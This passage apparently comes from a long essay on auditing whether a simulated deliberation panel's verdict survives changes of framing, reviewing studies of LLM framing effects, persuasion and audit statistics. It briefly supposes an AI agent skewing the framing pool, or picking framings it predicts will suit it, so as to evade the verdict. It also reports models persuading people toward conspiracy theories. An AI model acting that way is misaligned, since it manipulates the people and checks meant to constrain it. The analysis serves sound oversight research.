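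Reversing the order of the reasons switched the advice between recommending the action and advising against it in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in two messages instead of one switched it in 10–24%. Order made no significant difference on average when both reasons came in one message, but all four models tended to favor the second reason when they came separately.

This matters because a panel would normally read a long briefing in instalments and discuss it along the way. But the study used only two reasons and at most five turns, so it can't show whether the preference for the latest material would persist through a hundred documents or average out.

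Some of the movement may also be reasonable. As Tennant and colleagues acknowledge, a user who raises an objection after hearing the model's first reply might be hinting that they dislike the advice. The percentages also include some random variation between runs, because cost kept the researchers from repeating each conversation under several random seeds. But that can't be the whole explanation, since random variation wouldn't consistently favour the last reason.

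The study also tested how the models responded to added information. All four ignored irrelevant remarks about the weather and generally changed their advice when the user added a relevant fact. Three also moved slightly towards what the user said they wanted to do, by 2–6.5% of the scale on average. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant movement of that kind, but this is not clearly a strength, because it was also the least responsive to relevant new facts. In dilemmas about the conduct of AI systems, it barely moved when those facts favoured the action.

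### Retelling an everyday dispute

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 disputes from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in eleven ways, and four somewhat older models decided who was at fault. Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 rewritten posts. Both thought that every one preserved the central conflict, although 6% failed some other check, for instance because the tone had shifted.

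Minor edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than expected by chance, since the models' verdicts on 4–13% of the original posts differed between runs. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%. Those versions presented the story either as a general ethical problem in the first person or as an account of somebody called "the main person". Both also removed the forum's jargon, so it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from the point of view.

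Other rewrites added a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", and the models then tended to blame the narrator more. What other people thought is new information and at least weak evidence about who behaved badly, so it would be harsh to count this shift as a failure of invariance.

As in Smith's surveys, the unstable cases were mostly the unclear ones. Posts on which a model's own verdicts were inconsistent were more likely to get a different verdict when someone retold the story, and verdicts that blamed nobody were the most likely to change. An average over many easy questions is therefore a poor guide to the hard ones. An auditor who reports that 90% of verdicts survived a change of framing should also report how many of the questions were unclear.

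The way the question was asked affected verdicts even more than the story did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the model explained itself before or after giving its verdict, where the instructions appeared, and whether there were any instructions at all. Different structured ways of asking agreed on only 67.6% of verdicts, and only 35.7% of model-story pairs kept the same verdict across all three arrangements compared. In the notation V(q, f, b, r), such choices are part of V, so a test that varies only the framing would miss their effect. Having the models deliberate explicitly made their verdicts only slightly more stable.

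### People and their simulated counterparts

These figures are hard to compare with those for people because almost every experiment uses different materials. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, gave people and language models the same task. They asked 391 people in the UK how far they agreed with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, a randomly chosen half of the participants saw a statement in favour, and the rest saw one against. Everyone then read three comments from Reddit and rated the statement again. Six language models each simulated every participant, starting from that person's real first answer.

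The framing had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds after reading the comments. Three of the six models did show a significant effect on at least one topic. On basic income, for example, simulated participants run on Gemini 3 Flash lowered their support by 0.54 points on a five-point scale if they had seen the statement in favour, and by about 0.05 if they had seen the one against. The human participants lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively.

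Framing affected people's first answers on two of the three topics, where those who saw the favourable statement expressed more support. Reading more material changed some people's minds but didn't remove the influence of the first sentence they saw. If both groups then move by about the same amount, the original gap between them remains.

The statements weren't strictly equivalent either. One version said that everyone should receive a basic income and the other that there should be none, so somebody who wants it only for the poor could reject both. But the participants and the models saw the same pairs, so this doesn't explain why their updates differed. The models' significant shifts also went away from the wording they had seen, whereas people's first answers had leaned towards it. An auditor therefore can't estimate the framing effect in people just by scaling down the effect in a proxy.

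### What short experiments can tell us about a long deliberation

These results rule out the comfortable assumption that sensible deliberators will ignore presentation unless someone proves otherwise. They give much less help with the hope that a long enough deliberation converges. A small formula shows why. Let G₀ be the gap between a panel's verdicts under two framings at the start, such as the difference in the share of panellists who rank option A first. Suppose that each round of deliberation multiplies the gap by a constant k. After t rounds, it is

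Gₜ = k^t · G₀

If G₀ is 20 percentage points and k is 0.9, the gap falls below one point after 29 rounds, and a deliberation lasting centuries would remove it. If k is 1, the gap stays at 20 points however long the panel deliberates. If k is 1.02, the gap doubles in about 35 rounds. These values are invented, and a real k would probably change as the panel learned more, but for a very long deliberation k matters far more than G₀.

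Most of the experiments measure G₀, and the few that bear on k suggest different values. Druckman and Nelson's same-article groups suggest a value near 1, at least for one short conversation, while their mixed groups suggest a value near 0. Pohl and colleagues' results for human participants also suggest a value closer to 1. Tennant and colleagues found a larger order effect in longer conversations, but the information also arrived differently in those conversations, so they didn't just give the models more time to think about it.

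There is a good argument that k would eventually fall, because people with centuries to spare would probably describe the land question in hundreds of ways, including ones their briefing left out, and so become a mixed group. The philosophers' results suggest that this process could fail if the panel adopts a general principle early on, since it may then use that principle to decide which later descriptions deserve attention. Panellists who have concluded that existing people come first might see a moving account of the ten billion additional lives as an attempt to manipulate them.

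Druckman and Nelson also contacted their participants again about ten days later, and by then the effect of the articles had disappeared. People forget articles and come across other news in the meantime, so this is not clear evidence for convergence. A sealed panel gets no outside news and can reread its briefing at any time.

An auditor could estimate k for a proxy simulation by running the same panel under two framings for ten, a hundred and a thousand rounds and comparing the gap between the two verdicts at each length. A steady decline in the gap would be evidence only about the proxy. But if the gap had stopped shrinking by the hundredth round, the designer would need a specific reason to expect more rounds to close it.

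## Repeating the deliberation under randomly drawn framings

Even a long deliberation may not remove the influence of its starting text, so a designer can repeat it from many different texts and see how often the verdict changes. Drawing the texts at random prevents anyone from choosing them for the verdicts they produce.

The arithmetic is easiest for a yes/no verdict, such as whether the panel ranks option A, more people, first. The procedure has five steps.

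1. Build the framing pool and give each framing a weight, which is the chance that a draw will pick it.
2. Draw *n* framings at random.
3. Run the panel *m* times under each framing, with the same facts every time.
4. Take the majority answer of the *m* runs as the verdict for that framing, then compare verdicts across framings.
5. Report the share of reversals, meaning the share of framings whose verdict differs from the most common one. List those framings, and report *n* and *m*.

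The designer has to fix the pool of framings before anyone runs the panel, or they could drop the inconvenient ones. They also need a source of randomness that neither they nor the agent controls, because anyone who can repeat the draw can keep drawing until they like the sample. A public lottery held after the pool is published would do.

Step 4 needs a rule for runs that give no answer. In Wang and Zhang's voting game, each prompt drew 1,640 replies, of which 98 made no clear choice under the first prompt and 166 under the second. The researchers kept these replies in the total. Excluding them would raise the share choosing B from 4.3% to 4.5% under the first prompt and from 68.8% to 76.5% under the second. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) sensibly treats a model's run-to-run noise as undefined rather than zero when the model gives fewer than two valid answers, so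 that a model that refuses to answer doesn't look perfectly stable.

### Building the pool

A pool for the land question could vary the wording, the order of the three options, the order of the arguments in the briefing, and the descriptions that assign roles to the panellists ("you are an ecologist", "you speak for future generations"). Strictly, the order of the arguments belongs to the briefing *b* and the roles belong to the panel *V*, but one draw can set all four. With forty wordings, six orders of the options, 120 orders of five documents and four sets of roles, the pool contains 115,200 combinations.

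Drawing whole combinations is better than changing one thing at a time, because small changes can compound. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered standard test questions with typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks and paraphrases. When they applied two changes in sequence to questions for one small model, accuracy fell by up to about 45%, far more than after either change alone. The order of the changes also mattered.

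The question also has to stay the same in every variant. Romanou and colleagues counted a change as harmless if it kept the correct answer the same and removed nothing a reader needed to find that answer. Of the cases they checked, 99.8% met this standard. The land question has no answer key, so a tester has to rely on someone's judgment that two texts are equivalent.

A single faulty variant can distort the result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested models on a multiple-choice exam with five versions of the prompt. One version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on and got cut off. Messing excluded it, and differences between the remaining four prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off replies wrong, the figure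 would have been 70%. He requires every variant to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring.

If a language model writes all the paraphrases, they may be too much alike. Paraphrases by GPT-4o barely lowered the accuracy of seven of the eight models that Romanou and colleagues tested, whereas typos and spacing errors lowered it by 6 to 9 points. (GPT-5, the exception, lost nearly 6 points on the paraphrases.) One explanation they offer is that the rewriting made the language more standard and therefore easier. A pool of such standardized paraphrases could lack the awkward or loaded wording that a human author might use.

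### What a random draw prevents

In the earlier example, one framing in twenty leads the panel to rank C, preserved nature, first. A designer who can choose among sixty draft framings has about a 95% chance of getting that verdict. If a lottery picks the framing from a fixed pool, the chance is 5%, even if the designer can predict the verdict each framing would produce.

But somebody still has to write the pool, and they can skew the result even if every framing is fair by itself. Suppose the pool contains 100 framings, five of which favour C. An author who wants C could add 95 near-copies of those five, raising their share of the pool to 51%. An author who wants the panel to look reliable could instead add 900 near-copies of the other 95, cutting the share of reversals from 5% to 0.5%.

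The designer can limit this by grouping similar framings into families and giving each family the same total weight, so that adding similar framings to a family doesn't increase its influence. The author could then dispute the boundaries between families. That seems harder to exploit than a free choice of framing, but the agent still shouldn't write the pool or the grouping rules.

### Separating framing from noise

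To separate the effect of framing from run-to-run noise, let p_f be the probability that the panel answers yes under framing f, and let p̄ be the average of p_f across the pool. The variance of a single answer, from one run under one randomly drawn framing, then splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(p_f) + mean of p_f(1 − p_f)

The first part is the variance of p_f across framings, so it measures the effect of framing. The second is the average variance between runs of the same framing, which is noise. (The formula follows from writing Var(p_f) as the mean of p_f² minus p̄². The mean of p_f² then cancels.)

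The three invented panels below all answer yes 70% of the time.

| Panel | Across framings | Between runs | Total | Share due to framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every framing gives 70% yes | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0% |
| 70% of framings always give yes, 30% never do | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 100% |
| Half the framings give 90% yes, half give 50% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 19% |

A tester who runs each of twenty framings once can't tell these panels apart, because both will return about fourteen yeses. The difference becomes obvious with ten runs per framing, since the first panel usually gives between five and nine yeses under each framing, while the second always gives ten or none.

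Even with ten runs, noise makes the framings look more different than they are. For the first panel, the observed shares of yes will have a variance of about 0.021 across framings, although the true variance is zero. To correct for this, the tester can subtract an estimate of the noise, which is the average of s(1 − s)/(m − 1) across framings, where s is the observed share of yes under a framing and m is the number of runs per framing. The estimate is undefined when m = 1, because a single run per framing can't separate noise from the effect of framing. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so they treat their figures for the effect of wording, up to half of the total variance, as an upper bound.

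Noise also creates false reversals. Framing has no effect on the first panel, yet with one run per framing, the panel will return a no under 30% of framings. With five runs, the majority answer will be no for 16% of framings, and with fifteen runs, for 5%. An auditor who tests sixty framings fifteen times each should therefore expect about three apparent reversals from this panel. The auditor can rerun the framings that appeared to reverse the verdict and judge them only on the new runs.

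How much of the variation comes from framing rather than sampling noise depends heavily on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of a model's ideas, while repeated sampling from the same model explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. A tester can't assume these proportions hold for a question about values, and so needs to run a small pilot first.

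Setting the model's temperature to zero is a poor shortcut because, as Messing points out, it hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word, and at zero the model always picks the likeliest one. Suppose a panellist who answers with one word has a 51% chance of saying yes under one framing and 49% under another. At temperature zero, this difference of two percentage points can change the answer from always yes to always no. A fall from 95% to 55% would go unnoticed, because the answer would still always be yes.

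### Verdicts that change when the framing doesn't

Deliberation can add noise of its own, because each panellist reads what the others have written. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), committees of five language-model agents spent twenty rounds discussing policy questions with three options each. Repeated runs through commercial services diverged even with identical prompts and a temperature of zero.

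On one health question, the average distance between the preferences of repeated runs grew by about 2% a round when the agents were copies of one model without assigned roles, and by nearly 6% when they had roles. When the committee mixed models from several developers, the distance grew by 10% a round without roles and 5% with them. These rates correspond to a growth factor k above 1, although they describe gaps between reruns rather than between framings, and a gap can't grow forever. Role descriptions belong in the pool because assigning roles changed the growth rate in both committees.

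To remove this noise, Shimao and colleagues ran a smaller model on their own hardware, where exact reruns gave identical transcripts. They gave it twenty versions of each question: the original, ten rephrasings and nine that changed only the formatting. They checked by hand that each version kept every number, option and constraint. The final decision still often changed, and the gap between versions grew over the rounds on nearly every question. When the same agents judged without discussion, their decisions were often less affected by these changes.

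On the health question, the versions that differed only in formatting also diverged. A line break is unlikely to have given the committee a reason to prefer one health system over another. The discussion probably passed through some near-ties that any change of text could tip. The variance formula would attribute all of this variation to framing, because exact reruns never differ. A tester can check for this instability by including changes that couldn't matter to anyone, such as an extra space. If these reverse the verdict as often as the rephrasings do, the panel is probably unstable rather than swayed by particular words.

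In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) looked for the near-ties directly, without changing the framing. Five copies of a small model discussed three ways to finance universal health coverage, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers first confirmed that undisturbed replays were identical, then nudged the model's internal state at single tokens. The text changed within the next ten tokens after 604 of 5,120 nudges (11.8%) where the two most likely tokens had nearly equal scores, and after none of 2,560 where one token was clearly the most likely.

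They followed fifteen of the changed texts through the rest of the discussion. All fifteen transcripts continued to differ from the original. In four, a preference or decision also changed, and three of those four ended with a different final decision.

Three in fifteen is not a failure rate, because the researchers picked cases in which the text had already changed, and their artificial nudge differs from ordinary run-to-run noise. But the experiment shows that one word chosen by a narrow margin can alter a verdict even when every panellist receives the same framing. An auditor who saw such a change between two framings could easily mistake it for an effect of the framing.

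Shimao and colleagues found that committees diverged more slowly when each agent saw only the last three arguments instead of the last fifteen. Limiting what agents see is an awkward remedy for an idealized deliberation, which is meant to let people consider everything relevant to the question.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the auditor draws sixty framings, runs each often enough to be confident of its verdict, and finds no reversal. Reversals may still exist in the rest of the pool. If they make up a share R of the pool, by weight, the chance that n independent draws all miss them is

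(1 − R)^n

Setting this equal to 5% gives R ≈ 3/n. Surgeons use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to doctors who have yet to see a particular complication. If the complication hasn't occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

Sixty framings without a reversal therefore put the reversal rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. A pool with a true rate of 5% would pass the test only about one time in twenty. But if the panel answers 200 questions, each with a true reversal rate of 5%, about nine would pass by chance. A single reversal among the sixty framings would raise the bound to just under 8%.

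Running each framing more often doesn't tighten the bound. Sixty framings with thirty runs each require 1,800 deliberations, but n is still 60. Running one framing 1,800 times gives a very precise estimate of what the panel does under that framing, but almost no information about the others. Messing shows a similar mistake using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model answers. He had models judge the same contests and calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 contests, the intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because more data narrowed the interval around a number that depended on the arbitrary choice of judge and prompt.

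The 3/n rule also assumes independent trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. If the auditor draws six framings and has a model write ten near-copies of each, the sixty texts may carry little more information than six independent draws, for which the exact bound is 39%.

How to divide a budget between framings and runs depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose a panel's verdicts have a variance of 0.05 across framings and 0.16 between runs of the same framing, and the budget allows 600 deliberations. Running 600 framings once each estimates the average share of yes verdicts with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points for running twenty framings thirty times each. But single runs can't show which framings cause reversals. A reasonable compromise is to run many framings a few times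 each, then run those that look different many more times.

### Rare framings

Random draws often miss rare framings that reverse the verdict. If one framing in 1,000 reverses it, the chance that 300 draws all miss such a framing is 0.999^300, or 74%. The auditor needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Framings drawn | Bound on the reversal rate if all agree | Chance of missing a one-in-1,000 reversal | Deliberations, at 30 runs each |
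|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 94% | 1,800 |
| 300 | 1% | 74% | 9,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 90,000 |

Whether the auditor should worry about such a rare framing depends on how the framing for the real deliberation is chosen. If it is drawn at random, a reversal rate of one in 1,000 means a 0.1% chance of an unrepresentative verdict, which is small compared with the other things that could go wrong. But the rarity gives no protection if an agent chooses the framing and can predict verdicts well enough to find the one that suits it. Random draws measure how often a careless author would get an odd verdict, but they are little help in judging whether a determined author could get one, which requires a deliberate search for such framings.

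Defining value so that the verdict must be the same under every framing in the pool avoids the sampling problem in principle. In practice, the AI would have to establish that no framing in an enormous pool reverses the verdict. If it did so by checking a sample, the same arithmetic would apply to that sample.

### The same method in statistics

Statisticians have a similar problem. A researcher analysing data has to decide which outliers to remove, which variables to include and which model to fit, and several choices may be defensible. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every combination of the defensible choices, each called a specification, and reports all the results. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes a closely related method, in which the researcher lists the specifications that are justified, valid and not redundant, then plots their results.

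Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe how Simonsohn and colleagues applied specification-curve analysis to a claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. They reanalyzed the data under 1,728 specifications and found that the claim depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers. Identifying these choices is more useful than reporting only a percentage, because readers can ask whether removing the outliers was reasonable.

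The result of such a test depends heavily on which specifications it includes. Linde and colleagues recount a dispute over an analysis by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in political science are not robust. Auspurg objected that many of the specifications were poorly justified, some because they violated the assumptions of the statistical models. When she removed most of the unjustified ones, the results became more stable. Someone who wanted to discredit a panel's verdict could similarly fill the pool of framings with confusing texts. An agent might want to do this if an undefined verdict left it free to do what it preferred.

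The percentages are also easy to misread. Linde and colleagues cite warnings about an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most common result is the most likely to be correct. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) explicitly does not treat the specifications as a random sample of possible analyses. A framing audit does draw at random, so its 3/n bound is statistically valid for the pool it draws from. But the pool isn't a random sample of all the fair ways to put the question. Even if 95% of its framings lead the panel to rank A first, that doesn't mean A is 95% likely to be the right answer.

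Linde and colleagues would therefore draw a decision tree, pruned to the choices that make the most difference. For the land question, the tree might show that every reversal occurs when C is first on the list and the text also contains "newcomers". Neither feature would stand out if the tester examined them separately. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) describes a variant that suits verdicts better because it handles distinct outcomes instead of numerical estimates. It divides the possible presentations into regions that give the same outcome and searches for the boundaries between them. A designer could then see whether the real framing is well inside a region or close to a boundary.

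### What it costs

The most obvious drawback is the amount of computation required. A committee of five agents that talks for twenty rounds makes 100 calls to a language model. Running that deliberation thirty times under each of 3,000 framings would take nine million calls for a single question, and a deliberation lasting simulated centuries would take far more.

Estimating an average costs much less than searching for rare reversals. In one of Messing's safety tests, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as using one prompt and one judge, and reduced the error by only another 5%. The choice of judge mattered far more than the wording in that test. An auditor whose pilot gave the same result should probably spend the money on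 varying the panel.

Agreement on the pool could be harder to get than computing power. Someone who thinks existing people come first may consider "newcomers" a fair description of the ten billion additional people, while someone who wants option A may call it a slur. Each side has a reason to dispute every framing and its weight, because the pool determines how often its preferred verdict appears. The designer could run the test separately on each side's pool and report both results, but that would double the computation and wouldn't settle which pool counts if the results disagreed.

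The last problem arises only if the simulated people are detailed enough to matter morally. An accurate model of a person who deliberates for decades might have experiences, including boredom, grief and fear of the simulation ending. If a panel of twelve deliberates for fifty subjective years, one run would contain 600 years of experience. Testing one verdict with thirty runs under each of 3,000 framings would produce 54 million years. If those years are bad, the test could do more harm than many of the mistakes it is meant to catch.

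Someone who ranks A first because more good lives are better might dispute this and count the extra runs as a benefit, if the simulated lives are good. But the designer would be creating those people to serve as test subjects without their consent, and would probably have to end or erase most of them afterwards. Whether that is acceptable is the kind of question a designer might have hoped to leave to the panel.

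The designer could reduce the risk by testing simpler simulations that nobody thinks can suffer, though these may respond differently to framing. The designer could also stop the test at the first clear reversal, which saves the most runs when the verdict is fragile. Confirming a stable verdict still takes the full number of runs.

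## Searching for framings that overturn the verdict

Random draws tend to miss rare framings, but someone searching for one may find it quickly. *The overfitting utility problem for value learning AIs* gives an extreme example. An AI is unsure whether people value cake or death. They answer "Cake" to a dull question, but the AI can also find a seductive question that makes them answer "Death". An auditor could draw a thousand dull questions without learning that the answer can change.

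In the worst-case version of the test, therefore, the auditor runs the panel on the original texts, shows an author the verdict and offers a reward for an admissible framing or briefing that changes it. If the panel ranked A (more people) first, the author earns the reward by getting it to rank B or C first.

### The rules of the search

The auditor has to decide what the author may change. If the author may change only the framing f, the panel still has the same facts, so an overturned verdict points to wording or emphasis. If the author may also rewrite the briefing b, they can expose what it left out, but an overturned verdict is harder to interpret. The author shouldn't be able to alter the question itself, for instance by dropping an option.

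The rules should specify whether any reversal counts or only one towards an option named in advance. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had two older models pick the better of two chatbot answers in 100 cases. The models rarely changed their choices when the researchers repeated the question or neutrally asked them to reconsider, but 49% of choices reversed when a challenge favoured the other answer. In a separate check, the researchers decided which answer to favour without regard to the model's first choice. About 19% of choices changed, yet the models ended up with the favoured answer no more often than after a neutral request. The challenges seem to have made the models less settled in their choices without steering them towards the favoured answer. Unsettling a panel can reverse a choice between two options, but an author who wants a particular option out of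 three also has to steer the panel towards it.

At the 5% rate of false reversals in the earlier example, an author who makes 100 attempts will almost certainly get at least one by chance, so the auditor should pay only for reversals that reappear in fresh runs.

Finally, someone has to check that a successful text obeys the rules, and the checker's mistakes add up in the same way. If the checker wrongly admits 2% of forbidden texts, an author who submits 100 of them has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. A very persuasive author might also persuade the checker, who reads the same text as the panel.

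The checker can't always predict which way a text will shift the verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to the forum disputes in their study, the models blamed the narrator slightly more often. Similarly, a clumsy defence of option A might turn a panel against that option.

### What a reversal means

Suppose the author gets the panel to switch from A to C with a moving description of the last animals of their kind. The same text also argues that ten billion additional people could live somewhere else later, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. The panel may have switched because the description moved it, or because the argument is good and the original briefing left it out. In the second case, the auditor should correct the briefing rather than distrust the panel.

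To find out, the auditor can state the argument about extinction in plain words, add it to the original briefing, and run the panel again under the original framing. If the panel now ranks C first, the argument was enough to change the verdict. If it still ranks A first, the author's wording probably made the difference. That second result isn't conclusive, because a vivid description might help panellists understand what an extinction involves in a way the plain version doesn't. An argument can also persuade the panel without being sound, so somebody should look for a reply to it.

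If the argument changes the verdict, the auditor can hire another author to defend A against the improved briefing. If the panel returns to A, then switches to C again after a further argument and stays there whatever anyone adds, that suggests it had been missing relevant considerations. If it changes sides every time, it may be following whoever wrote last.

When nobody earns the reward, the auditor learns only that this author failed to overturn the verdict within this budget. The 3/n rule for random draws doesn't apply, because the author's attempts are not a random sample of the possible texts.

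A search may also fail to overturn the verdict because whoever wrote the framings did not try. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. When instructed to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations. An auditor who used such a model to write framings could mistake its reluctance for evidence that the verdict is robust.

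### An author who can overturn anything

The main difficulty with the test is choosing how strong the author should be. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) points out that we see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with, but generally object to brainwashing. He asks what happens when the conversation and the brainwashing are the same thing. An author who could brainwash through pleasant conversation could reverse any verdict, including the correct ones, so every verdict would fail the test, while a weak author would let nearly all of them pass.

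*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on where current systems fall between these extremes. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human persuader or an AI, and rated it again. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with the control, AI raised agreement by about 14 points, more than any group of human persuaders did.

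| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

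The debaters included four world champions, and the most successful persuaders could win £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

So current AI is very persuasive, but within limits. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of humans. If panellists changed sides at the same rates, and nobody who already agreed with the author switched away, the human persuaders could overturn majorities of up to 66–76%, depending on the group, and the AI could overturn majorities of up to 96%. The same panel, ranking A first by 80% to 20%, would therefore pass the test with any of these human authors and fail it with the AI.

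This is only a rough calculation. People in a majority of 96% are probably harder to move than the average opponent of a policy, and these persuaders could answer each person's objections, which a written briefing can't do. AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. An auditor should therefore let the panel deliberate for a while after reading the author's text before recording a reversal.

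Nobody can show a panel the correct answer to a question of values such as the land question, so the panel also can't learn from experience which authors to distrust. Learning the correct answers helps people resist bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss difficult reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-right adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

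It's unclear whether more capable panellists would resist better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. But in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested nine mostly older models and found that the more capable ones resisted misleading pressure better on factual questions, but found no such trend on moral ones.

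A reversal in a panel of models may not carry over to people. According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models give more weight than people do to signs of credibility and to whether an argument stays on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. An author who practises on models may therefore learn to exploit weaknesses that people don't share and overlook the weaknesses people have.

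The auditor can at least measure the author's strength before relying on the result. First, the author tries to overturn verdicts that are obviously right, such as a preference for eighty-year lives over eighty-day ones. Then the author tries to overturn verdicts from panels that the auditor has deliberately made sensitive to some phrase. An author who overturns 2% of the obvious verdicts and finds 80% of the planted weaknesses would be useful. If the rates are 0% and 10%, the author misses most of the planted weaknesses, so failing to overturn a verdict is little evidence that it is robust. An author who scores 100% on both overturns sound verdicts as easily as fragile ones, and the auditor can't use the results to tell them apart.

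An author who passes this check may still be too persuasive for contested questions. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave advisers an advantage only if participants were already very confident of their answers. The obvious verdicts may survive because participants are so confident of them, while the same author could overturn any verdict on the land question, right or wrong.

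The designer has even less control over how persuasive the author is when the test is part of the definition of value. If a verdict counts only when no admissible text would reverse it, it must survive every admissible text that the best possible persuader could write. The designer would have to limit either the texts or the author.

### Truthfulness, length and a right of reply

One limit on the search is to require that framings be truthful, because a reward for reversals otherwise encourages lying. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 participants and found that where training and prompting methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. Readers are unlikely to correct for this, because in the 2026 experiments the share of a persuader's claims that were false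 barely correlated with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Costello and colleagues tested a rule telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Each participant had chosen a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. When GPT-4o argued for the theories, it raised belief in them by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale without the rule and by about 4.6 points with it. Its arguments against the theories were about as effective with the rule as without it.

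Part of that drop came from the 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory. When it did, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. It still made some false claims, but it could mislead people with true ones too, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Requiring truthfulness therefore helps, but both invented framings of the land would meet that requirement.

A limit on length looks promising because the AI's advantage seems to depend on how much it writes. In the 2026 experiments it averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the elite debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

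But the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion. The researchers also restricted length and speed together, and speed hardly matters to a panel that can spend a year on a page. A word limit also wouldn't exclude the two framings of the land, which are both under forty words. It would mostly restrict the briefing, where a sound argument about population or ecology may need the space.

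A right of reply lets someone answer the author before the panel decides. Costello and colleagues found that correction can be very effective. In their first experiment, a model without its usual safeguards raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 13.6 points. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and another conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Speaking last doesn't seem to fully explain this, because in a later experiment a final correction did not undo the effect of arguments against the theories.

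These participants heard from a trusted source that the first speaker had deceived them, which made the reply unusually strong. If the author has written only true sentences, the reply has to explain what the author left out or overstated, and the panel may still find the author more convincing. The person replying also needs comparable skill. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates in which an older model faced experienced human debaters who could answer it. The model won 51.2%, so neither side had much of an advantage. But the judges rated the debates rather than reporting changes in their own views, and newer models may do better. A reply with equal space and skill turns this safeguard into two-sided briefing, which has its own problems.

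The auditor could also ban particular techniques, such as flattery or invented experts. *How much can value learning be disentangled* suggests that if we rule out specific practices and give an AI values partly aligned with ours, we might make it very unlikely to manipulate us much, even if nobody can draw a general line between manipulation and explanation. But choosing what to ban also involves values. *Our values are underdefined changeable and manipulable* compares this kind of choice to deciding whether people's drunken behaviour reveals their true values, which they will probably decide while sober. A ban on emotional language would similarly assume that a calm panellist judges the loss of a species better than a grieving one.

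### Persuaders who could have argued the opposite

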